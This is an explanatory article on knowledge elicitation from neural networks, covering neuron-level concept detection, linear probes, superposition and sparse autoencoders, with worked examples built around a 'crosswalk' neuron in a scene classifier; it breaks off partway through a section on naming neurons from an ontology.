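# Knowledge elicitation from neural networks: extracting concepts, abstractions and analogies and matching them to external knowledge

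## What it means to extract knowledge from a neural network

Knowledge elicitation from neural networks means finding out what a trained network has learned and writing it down in terms that a person or a reasoning program can use. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm uses examples to tune those numbers until the program's answers are mostly right. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and no part of the network lists them.

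Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as street, highway, skyscraper and kitchen. "Crosswalk" was not one of the ten, but one unit inside the network responded to most photographs of crosswalks and to a much smaller share of other photographs. The conclusion that the network has the concept of a crosswalk combines several claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

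### Networks, activations and representations

A photograph enters this network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers x₁, x₂, … that reach it by its own weights w₁, w₂, …, adds up the products and a constant b, and in the most common design outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

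a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with each photograph. One layer near the end of the network has 64 neurons, so each photograph produces a list of 64 activations there. This list is a vector, called the layer's representation of the photograph. The later calculations that classify the photograph as "street" or "kitchen" use only these 64 numbers.

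Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but the printout doesn't show what they represent. We can't interpret an activation of 4 in neuron 1 until we know which pictures produce high values there and how later calculations use them. Training also doesn't confine each concept to one neuron, so a concept may be spread across many neurons, and a single neuron may respond to several things.

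Researchers now disagree about how serious this second obstacle is. Those who study language models largely moved from single neurons to substitutes such as the sparse autoencoder, a second model that re-describes each activation vector using a large learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the neurons themselves give an equally sparse description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. It also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader can recover the fact from them, but only by interpreting many neurons together.

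### Concepts and external knowledge

A concept here is a property that a set of inputs share and that a person could name or learn to recognise. This includes patterns that have no word yet. Where a word does exist, it has to come from external knowledge, which can be labels, human judgements, an ontology or a knowledge graph. An ontology is a formal list of classes and the relations between them, such as "a skyscraper is a building". A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as "crosswalk – part of – street".

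Dalal and colleagues used a simple ontology as their external knowledge, a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Their photographs came with lists of the objects in them, and a program linked each object to the class with exactly the same spelling. The network was not trained on the lists or the hierarchy, which were used only afterwards to describe its behaviour. They also limited that description, because a method can return only names that are in its vocabulary.

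### Abstraction and analogy

People who know a concept can usually apply it to new kinds of cases. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) gives the example of "bridge", which English speakers use for a span over a river, the top of a nose, a passage in a song and a short-term loan. An abstraction is a representation that keeps what different cases share and drops what is particular to each. An analogy is a mapping between two situations that preserves the relations among their parts.

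*Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) gives the classic psychological account of how such a mapping works. It describes each situation in terms of objects, attributes and relations. An attribute applies to one object, as in YELLOW(sun), while a relation connects two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in CAUSES(ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)).

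Take the analogy "the atom is like the solar system". The hearer first pairs the objects, sun with nucleus and planet with electron, and then follows three rules. Discard the attributes: the nucleus is not yellow. Try to keep the relations: the electron revolves around the nucleus. Where there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that belong to an interconnected system, a preference that Gentner named systematicity. The third rule explains why "more massive than" carries over from sun and planet to nucleus and electron while "hotter than" does not. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution constrain one another through a single set of equations,

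F = G · m(sun) · m(planet) / R² = m(planet) · a(planet) = m(sun) · a(sun),

where F is the force, G the gravitational constant, m a mass, R the distance and a, in this formula, an acceleration. Equations of the same form hold for the atom, with electric charges replacing the masses in the first expression. Temperature appears in neither set.

The same machinery separates analogy from its neighbours, as Gentner's classification shows.

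| Comparison | Attributes carried over | Relations carried over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system is like our solar system |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Abstraction | Few, because the starting point has few | Many | The atom is a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
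| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Analogy can also produce abstraction. According to *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), comparing two cases makes their common structure stand out, and people may then keep that structure as a general schema, especially if it has a label.

If a network classified a zebra's flank as a crosswalk, it would be matching only their appearance. Treating a railway level crossing as a kind of crosswalk would be an analogy, because cars must stop for whatever crosses at both, even though the level crossing has no stripes and is crossed by trains instead of pedestrians.

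Mitchell objects that structure-mapping theory and the computer program built on it require descriptions that someone has already divided into objects, attributes and relations. Real situations do not divide so cleanly, and "bridge", for example, can be any of the three. The problem is harder with a neural network, because an activation vector has no marked places for objects and relations. To test a network for analogy in Gentner's sense, researchers must first extract the objects and relations that the mapping would connect.

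### Where the aim comes from

In the 1990s, researchers working on rule extraction tried to turn small trained networks into lists of if-then rules. Others were trying to build systems that contained both networks and explicit symbols, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet) dates early attempts to the late 1980s. One argument for the approach is that people can inspect and check reasoning done in symbols.

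A third motive was to understand deep networks for their own sake. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One unit had become an airplane detector, although the training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". A threshold on the unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

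Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, classify methods of combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge by the direction in which information moves. Lowering compresses symbolic knowledge, such as a knowledge graph, into a form that a network can absorb. Lifting extracts information from a network's patterns and maps it to symbols that a symbolic system can reason with. For example, lowering would build "a crosswalk is part of a street" into the scene classifier, while lifting would read the classifier's activations and write down "this photograph contains a crosswalk". Sheth and colleagues judge that lowering loses some of the meaning because compressed graphs represent relations poorly. They also count a language model passing a sum to a calculator as lifting, although this happens without anyone examining the model's internals. Extraction from activations is a narrower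 and more demanding kind of lifting.

### From a pattern to something usable

Extracting knowledge from a neural network has five steps: find a pattern, name it, check it, relate it to other patterns, and use it. Dalal and colleagues carried out the first three on each of their 64 neurons. To find a pattern, they ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the activations. For neuron 1, they separated the photographs that produced at least 80% of its highest activation from those that produced 20% or less. To name the pattern, they used a reasoning program to search the Wikipedia hierarchy for a class that fitted the objects in the first group but not those in the second. The program returned "cross_walk".

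To check whether "crosswalk" was the right name for neuron 1, they collected 233 new pictures by searching the web for that name and put 186 of them through the network. The neuron activated on 165 of these (88.7%). It also activated on 28.9% of the pictures found by searching for other labels. On the 47 crosswalk pictures held back for a second test, its average activation was 4.17, compared with 0.67 on other pictures.

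*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different network design and different photographs. It also found a crosswalk neuron, with an average activation of 3.20 on crosswalk pictures and 0.29 on others, so the first one was probably not an accident of one training run. But the method confirmed labels for only 32 of the layer's 64 neurons.

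The fourth step relates the named pattern to other patterns. For example, a crosswalk is part of a street and often appears with cars. The fifth step uses the result, perhaps in a rule such as "a photograph with a crosswalk and cars shows a street", or to find out why a picture was misclassified. An error in one step affects the steps after it. If neuron 1 really responds to road junctions in general, the rule about crosswalks is wrong even if the logic that applies it is sound, and the neuron must be renamed.

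### Four claims about one neuron

The statement "this network knows about crosswalks" can mean that someone can decode information about crosswalks from the network, that the network uses this information, that it matches the human concept, or that it supports reasoning. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Decoding requires only that a reader outside the network can recover the information. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a label from activations. Dalal and colleagues trained a linear probe on all 64 activations together for each of 69 concepts, and the probes averaged 91.5% accuracy on held-out pictures. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines a representation φ(O) of an observation O as encoding a property M if the mutual information I(φ(O); M), which measures how much one reveals about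 the other, exceeds a threshold δ > 0. Decodability also depends on the kind of reader and the error one will accept. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the eye, where signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, but not in a form that a linear reader can pick out. So if a linear probe for "crosswalk" failed, the activations might still contain the information.

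Successful decoding also does not show that a network uses the decoded information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to language models that carry grammatical information their task does not require. Testing for use takes an intervention, which means changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Bau and colleagues set 4 of the 512 units in one layer to zero. These units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and without them the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units removed, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all 365 scenes barely changed. This is good evidence that the network uses those units to recognize ski resorts. There is no comparable evidence for neuron 1, because Dalal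 and colleagues recorded when it activates but did not switch it off.

Even interventions can give misleading results. Hu and colleagues note that when one component is removed, others partly compensate, so the effect may be small even if the network was using that component. A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does.

Whether a pattern matches the human concept depends on which inputs it includes and excludes. Most of the crosswalk pictures that neuron 1 missed were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. The pictures without crosswalks that activated it often showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes; 48% of the pictures found by searching for "bushes, bush" activated it. Dalal and colleagues count a label as confirmed when at least 80% of its own pictures activate the neuron, regardless of how many other pictures do. Given 1,000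 photographs, 100 of them with crosswalks, neuron 1 would at the measured rates activate on about 89 of the 100 and about 260 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of its activations would indicate a crosswalk. A stricter threshold would probably help, since the activations on crosswalk pictures are much stronger. At the current threshold, "crosswalk" is a fair description of what activates the neuron most strongly, but a given activation doesn't reliably indicate a crosswalk. A network may also depend heavily on a pattern that matches no human concept, so evidence that the network uses a pattern doesn't establish a match either.

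The claim about reasoning is the most demanding. A person who understands crosswalks can work out that a driver should slow down, or that a crosswalk painted in an unfamiliar colour is still one. The solar system allows a sharper test than a street scene because its laws are known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet. Its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the slice of data. The model predicted orbits well without the system of relations that, on Gentner's account, makes the solar system useful for analogies.

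That result depended on how the model was built. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the input format, which split each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training sequences. A transformer with access to positions far back along the orbit then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of Newton's forces. Good orbit predictions alone therefore do not show which kind of knowledge a model holds. Finding out requires examining the model's internals or testing it on a new task where the two kinds would lead to different answers.

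In this case physicists already knew the law and could recognise it. Hu and colleagues argue that when nobody knows the answer in advance, a mechanism found inside a model is only a hypothesis about the world, because the model may have reached its predictions through a different mechanism from the one in nature. Testing the hypothesis requires new observations or experiments that do not rely on the model.

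## Finding candidate patterns: neurons, probes and sparse features

A candidate for a concept can be a single neuron, like the crosswalk neuron, a direction in representation space that a probe learns from labelled examples, or one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. All three come from the same activations, and in a layer of two neurons we can work out by hand what each method would find.

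### Single neurons and superposition

Neurons are the easiest place to look because they need no labels or second model, and they are the same for everyone with a copy of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons in language models by reading what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

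The drawback is that one neuron may respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They usually explain them by superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network needs to represent three concepts, "crosswalk", "car" and "oven". A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network spaces three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

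d₁ = (1, 0) for crosswalk
d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) for car
d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866) for oven

The activation vector is the sum of the directions for the concepts in the picture, each multiplied by its strength. (Activations can be negative here, as at many points in a language model.) At strength 2, a crosswalk alone gives (2, 0), a car alone (−1, 1.73) and an oven alone (−1, −1.73). Neuron 1 rises for crosswalks and falls for cars and ovens, while neuron 2 rises for cars and falls for ovens. Neither neuron corresponds to a single concept, even though the network is working correctly.

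The scheme depends on sparsity, which means few concepts are present at once. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as for an empty picture. If each concept appears independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that contain any concept contain more than one. That share rises to about a third if each concept appears in 30% of pictures.

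Real layers have more room. In a layer with 768 neurons, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. If 40 concepts are active at equal strength, the overlaps shift the reading of any one by roughly √40 × 0.036, or 23% of that strength. With 400 active concepts, the error is 72%. So a network can store thousands of directions in such a layer as long as each input activates only a few. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small trained networks in 2022. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) confirms some of their findings mathematically, with error bounds that are tight when inputs are very sparse.

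### Directions learned from labelled examples

Someone who already knows which concept to look for, and has examples of it, can let a probe combine all the neurons. A linear probe computes

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant and p(h) is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training chooses w and b to minimise

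L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

over N examples, with y = 1 where the concept is present and y = 0 where it is absent. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples. The direction of w is then a concept vector.

A probe for "car" in the two-neuron layer can use w = (−0.5, 0.866) and classify a picture as containing a car when w·h exceeds 0.5. If every concept present has strength 2, w·h is 2 for a car alone, 1 for a car with either a crosswalk or an oven, and 0 or less for pictures without a car. The probe fails only when all three concepts appear together. Neuron 2 alone would do worse, because an oven cancels the car's effect and returns the neuron to 0.

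The probe's weak point is its labels. Suppose every crosswalk picture in the training set also contains a car, and the other pictures contain none of the three concepts. The positive examples lie at (1, 1.73) and the negative ones at (0, 0), so the probe learns the direction (0.5, 0.866), which is halfway between crosswalk and car. It gives the same value, 1, to a crosswalk alone and to a car alone. Testing on held-out pictures with the same pairing would not reveal the problem, because the probe would classify them all correctly. The training and test sets both need pictures of crosswalks without cars and of cars without crosswalks.

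Concept activation vectors, a method from researchers at Google, add a test of whether the network's answer is sensitive to the direction. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", one collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the stripes. Let g(h) be the zebra score that the later layers compute from the activations h. The sensitivity for a picture x is the derivative of that score in the direction v:

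S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g(h(x) + εv) − g(h(x))] / ε = ∇g(h(x)) · v

If the gradient ∇g for one zebra picture is (0.8, −0.3) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. The method computes the share of zebra pictures with positive S. A meaningless direction can produce a high share by luck, so researchers repeat the procedure with different random pictures and compare the results with those for vectors trained to separate one random set of pictures from another.

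The share counts a tiny positive sensitivity the same as a large one, and a derivative describes only very small steps. If the examples confuse two concepts, such as crosswalks and the cars that appear with them, the vector will too. But the method lets people test concepts that weren't in the network's training labels, and related concept vectors from the chess program AlphaZero have been used to teach grandmasters.

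### Choosing the layer

Each of these searches takes place at a particular layer. Early layers of an image classifier respond mostly to edges and textures, and later ones to objects and their parts. Close to the output, a network may discard information that doesn't affect its final answer. With a language model, researchers must also choose a position in the text and which activations to read, often those of the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

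When labelled examples are available, researchers usually train the same kind of probe at every layer and compare accuracy on held-out examples. They need one set of examples to choose the layer and another to report its accuracy, because the highest score can be inflated by chance. On 100 test pictures, half of which contain the concept, a probe that is no better than chance scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 12 such probes, one per layer, will score about 58% if their errors are independent. The layer with the highest accuracy is where the concept is easiest to read, but the network may use the concept at a different layer.

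Sparse autoencoders take more compute to train, so researchers often choose a layer that earlier work used. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on layer 8 of the 12-layer language model GPT-2 Small because an earlier study had used that layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a dictionary for one layer captures how a feature looks there, but not how it develops from layer to layer. Neurons may be easier to compare across layers. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers of a language model, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

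### Dictionaries learned without labels

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Older methods that need no labels, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are neurons, so in the two-neuron layer they could not return all three concepts. A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than there are neurons. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

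f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty proportional to the total feature strength, which favours explanations that use few features. A larger λ makes the explanations sparser but increases the error. Training holds each decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

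In this example, the encoder and decoder both use the three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, and the constants are zero. The encoder computes the dot product of x with each direction and sets negative results to zero. For a crosswalk alone, x = (2, 0), the dot products are (2, −1, −1) and the features are (2, 0, 0), which is correct. For a crosswalk and a car together, each at strength 2, x = (1, 1.73), the dot products are (1, 1, −2) and the features are (1, 1, 0). These features identify the correct two concepts, but at half their true strength, because the dot product of the two concepts' directions is −0.5.

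Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature shrinking and show that it can make concepts vanish entirely. On the same three directions, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. Shrinking can also change how concepts rank by strength. In another of their examples, two concepts have opposite directions, and the strongest concept in the input falls from 1.0 to 0.2, below a concept of strength 0.5 that has its own neuron.

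More training doesn't solve this problem. Cui and colleagues prove that when the overlapping directions form regular patterns like this triangle, an encoder of this kind already achieves the lowest possible reconstruction error. They can guarantee full recovery only in the limit where concepts become so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Their model is simpler than most autoencoders in use, since it has no bias terms or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder. They propose giving less weight to reconstructing neurons that mix many concepts, which produced more interpretable features in their experiments.

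The sparsity charge causes a separate kind of shrinking, which affects even a lone concept. For the crosswalk at strength 2, training minimises (2 − f)² + λf, and the best f is 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 the feature reads 1.8. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the charge and limiting the number of active features directly:

f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a small term that revives features that have stopped activating. TopK doesn't remove the shrinking caused by overlap, and a small k can force the autoencoder to drop features that are present. At k = 1, it would have to drop either the crosswalk or the car. The limit is also the same for every input, whether it shows a blank wall or a busy street. During training, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead, so some inputs can use more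 features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, but this makes it harder to aim for a particular number of active features.

A better encoder can recover what a single multiplication misses. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes an encoder based on matching pursuit, which picks the direction that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left. If we apply this to (1, 1.73) and allow only positive strengths, the first step assigns 1 to "crosswalk" and leaves (0, 1.73). The second assigns 1.5 to "car". After four steps the strengths are 1.75 and 1.875, and further steps bring both towards the true value of 2. This encoder is slower because each step needs the result of the one before.

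### Choosing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 activations, and varied only the number of directions. Four of the eight show the pattern. The last column measures how much the language model's prediction error changes when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations. A value of 100% means predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0% means they are as bad as with the layer set to zero.

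| Directions in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Reconstruction error | Prediction loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better with about the same number of active features, but the features themselves change with size. Some are new. The dictionary of 1,536 directions contained 657 features with no close match in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other features split into more specific versions. In earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, had split into one for letters, one for digits and one for ordinary text that had been encoded.

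A larger dictionary can also merge concepts into single features. For pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms, a dictionary with six features can describe each picture with two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one feature is active per picture. The sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although it contains no new information and no longer has a feature for "blue". To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. It rebuilt a direction for Albert Einstein from directions for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given such a list of parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts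 accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features were not simply combinations of these parts.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. A search for a broad concept such as "vehicle" should include small dictionaries, because large ones may represent the concept only in pieces, or may have a feature for it that fails to activate when a more specific one does. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found this second failure, called absorption, in image models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*

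### Neurons or features?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median for the autoencoder's features was 12. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary of features would contain the network's true features, a "canonical" set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Results from GPT-2 Small count against this, because the small dictionaries were incomplete and many directions in the large ones could be broken down.

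*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons, now attributes them to the architecture of Inception v1 and weak tools for examining it. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with modern architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data. When a network had less capacity, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. The effect of architecture may also limit what we can conclude from *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, which found principal components more complete and easier to interpret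 than neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that rises for one concept and falls for another counts as two poles with one job each. Many apparent mixtures consist of jobs that grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

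Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output, not only at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about password-cracking software and in another about the Bible. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This helps explain how unrelated inputs can activate a neuron that, as their sampling found, almost never contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

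Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how much a language model's predictions depend on its most strongly activated neurons. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Using short descriptions of neurons, a second model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

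A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that the sparsity figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always active. Once that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

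These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. The reply counts how many neurons matter on each token, while Cammarata's estimate concerns what each neuron does, so both can be right. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons per token by hand, even if each has a clear function. A neuron with one main function also need not be the only neuron for its concept. When extracting a particular concept, individual neurons are worth checking first, because this takes little work and Arora and colleagues found that they give as sparse a description as autoencoder features. If no single neuron fits and labels exist, a probe can combine several. Autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, though whether they beat simpler methods in practice needs testing.

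### When activations determine the concepts

A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still contain the wrong concepts. In the two-neuron layer, crosswalk and car at strength 2 each produce the activation (1, 1.73). Crosswalk at 3, car at 3 and oven at 1 together produce the same activation. If strengths may be negative, so does oven alone at −2. All three descriptions have zero reconstruction error, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

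Statisticians call a set of concepts identifiable if it is the only set that fits the data, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) derives a classic guarantee of identifiability. The guarantee assumes that activations are weighted sums of concept directions and that at most s concepts are active at once, in sufficiently varied combinations. The concepts are then identifiable, apart from their order and scale, if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The number is 2s because two different descriptions of the same vector use at most 2s directions between them. Subtracting one description from the other would give a weighted sum of those directions that equals zero even though some weights are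 not zero, which linear independence rules out.

In a plane, any three directions are linearly dependent, so for our two neurons the guarantee holds only when s = 1, the case in which the simple encoder also worked. A layer with 768 neurons could in principle support up to 384 concepts at once, far more than the 35 to 44 active features in GPT-2 Small. But ordinary sparse autoencoders do not require their directions to be independent in this way, so the guarantee does not cover them unless someone checks the dictionary after training. Squires and Ravikumar also rederive a guarantee that does not need sparsity. It requires that there be no more concepts than neurons, that the concepts vary independently, and that at most one of them follow a bell curve. Crosswalks and cars would fail the independence requirement because they tend to appear together.

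Independence in this strict sense is not enough for noisy data, because directions that are almost dependent leave almost as much room for error. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a condition that measures how close to dependent the directions are. For a dictionary D and a list of feature strengths z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

A small δ means different lists of strengths produce clearly different activations. For the crosswalk and car together, ‖z‖² = 8 and ‖Dz‖² = 4, so δ must be at least 0.5. For all three concepts at equal strength, Dz = 0, which pushes δ to 1 and makes the condition useless. Checking every combination in a large dictionary would take too long. Nelson and colleagues prove that checking the combinations that arise from pairs of inputs in the data is enough, provided the data are varied enough. For instance,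 the data must not contain two features that always appear together. If crosswalks and cars always did, no method could separate the two from activations alone.

Nelson and colleagues also distinguish the stability of the dictionary from the stability of feature activity. They prove that two training runs can produce the same dictionary and reconstruct the activations equally well, yet disagree about which features are active on a given input. Stability checks should therefore compare feature strengths on the same inputs as well as the dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues improved stability and reduced reconstruction error with small changes to the TopK design. One change allows negative strengths, so a single entry can replace the two that standard autoencoders often use for a direction and its near opposite.

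All of these guarantees assume that each concept is a straight line in representation space, but some concepts may not be. In GPT-2, a group of features for the days of the week traces out a circle. A sparse autoencoder will still reconstruct such a circle, but only from straight pieces. Researchers disagree about what circles mean. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated concepts that are straight lines.

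Some evidence suggests that autoencoders recover structure shared across networks. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on many models, including image and text models. They then compared the similarities between items in one model with the similarities between the same items in another. These similarities often matched more closely when they were computed from sparse features than from the original activations. This is weaker evidence than finding the same concepts in both models, because two models can represent a crosswalk as similar to a road junction without having matching features for either.

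*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) emphasises that researchers can directly check whether an autoencoder has found the true concepts only on artificial data generated from known concepts. For a real network, a practical substitute is to train several autoencoders from different random starting points and keep the features that recur with similar directions and similar strengths on the same inputs. These features are better candidates for names because a feature that appears in only one run may reflect the accidents of that run. A recurring feature could still be a mixture, such as "crosswalk with cars", if the data rarely show one without the other.

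## Naming a pattern from an ontology, a vocabulary or a language model's description

A feature that recurs across training runs still has no name. To find one, researchers gather the inputs that activate it strongly, look for what they have in common, and express this in words from an external source. In 2017 Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which took its names from a set of pictures that people had labelled in detail. For each label, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the method computes the intersection over union:

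IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the label applies) / (pixels where at least one of the two holds)

If a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, the label "tree" covers 1,500, and the two overlap on 500, their intersection over union (IoU) is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The label with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's name. This works only for concepts that somebody has labelled in the pictures.

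Later methods choose from much larger sets of names. A reasoning program can search an ontology, an image-text model can compare pictures with a long list of words, or a language model can write a description. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) tests all three on the scene classifier with the crosswalk neuron.

### Concept induction over an ontology

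The classifier, a standard image network called ResNet50V2, assigned 86.5% of the validation photographs to the correct scene type out of ten. The photographs and their object lists come from the ADE20K dataset. Dalal and colleagues examined 64 neurons, 14 of which did not activate on any of the 1,370 test photographs.

For each of the other 50 neurons, the positive set P contains the photographs that activated the neuron to at least 80% of its peak, and the negative set N contains those that activated it to at most 20%. Photographs in between are not used. Dalal and colleagues describe the two thresholds as their best guess.

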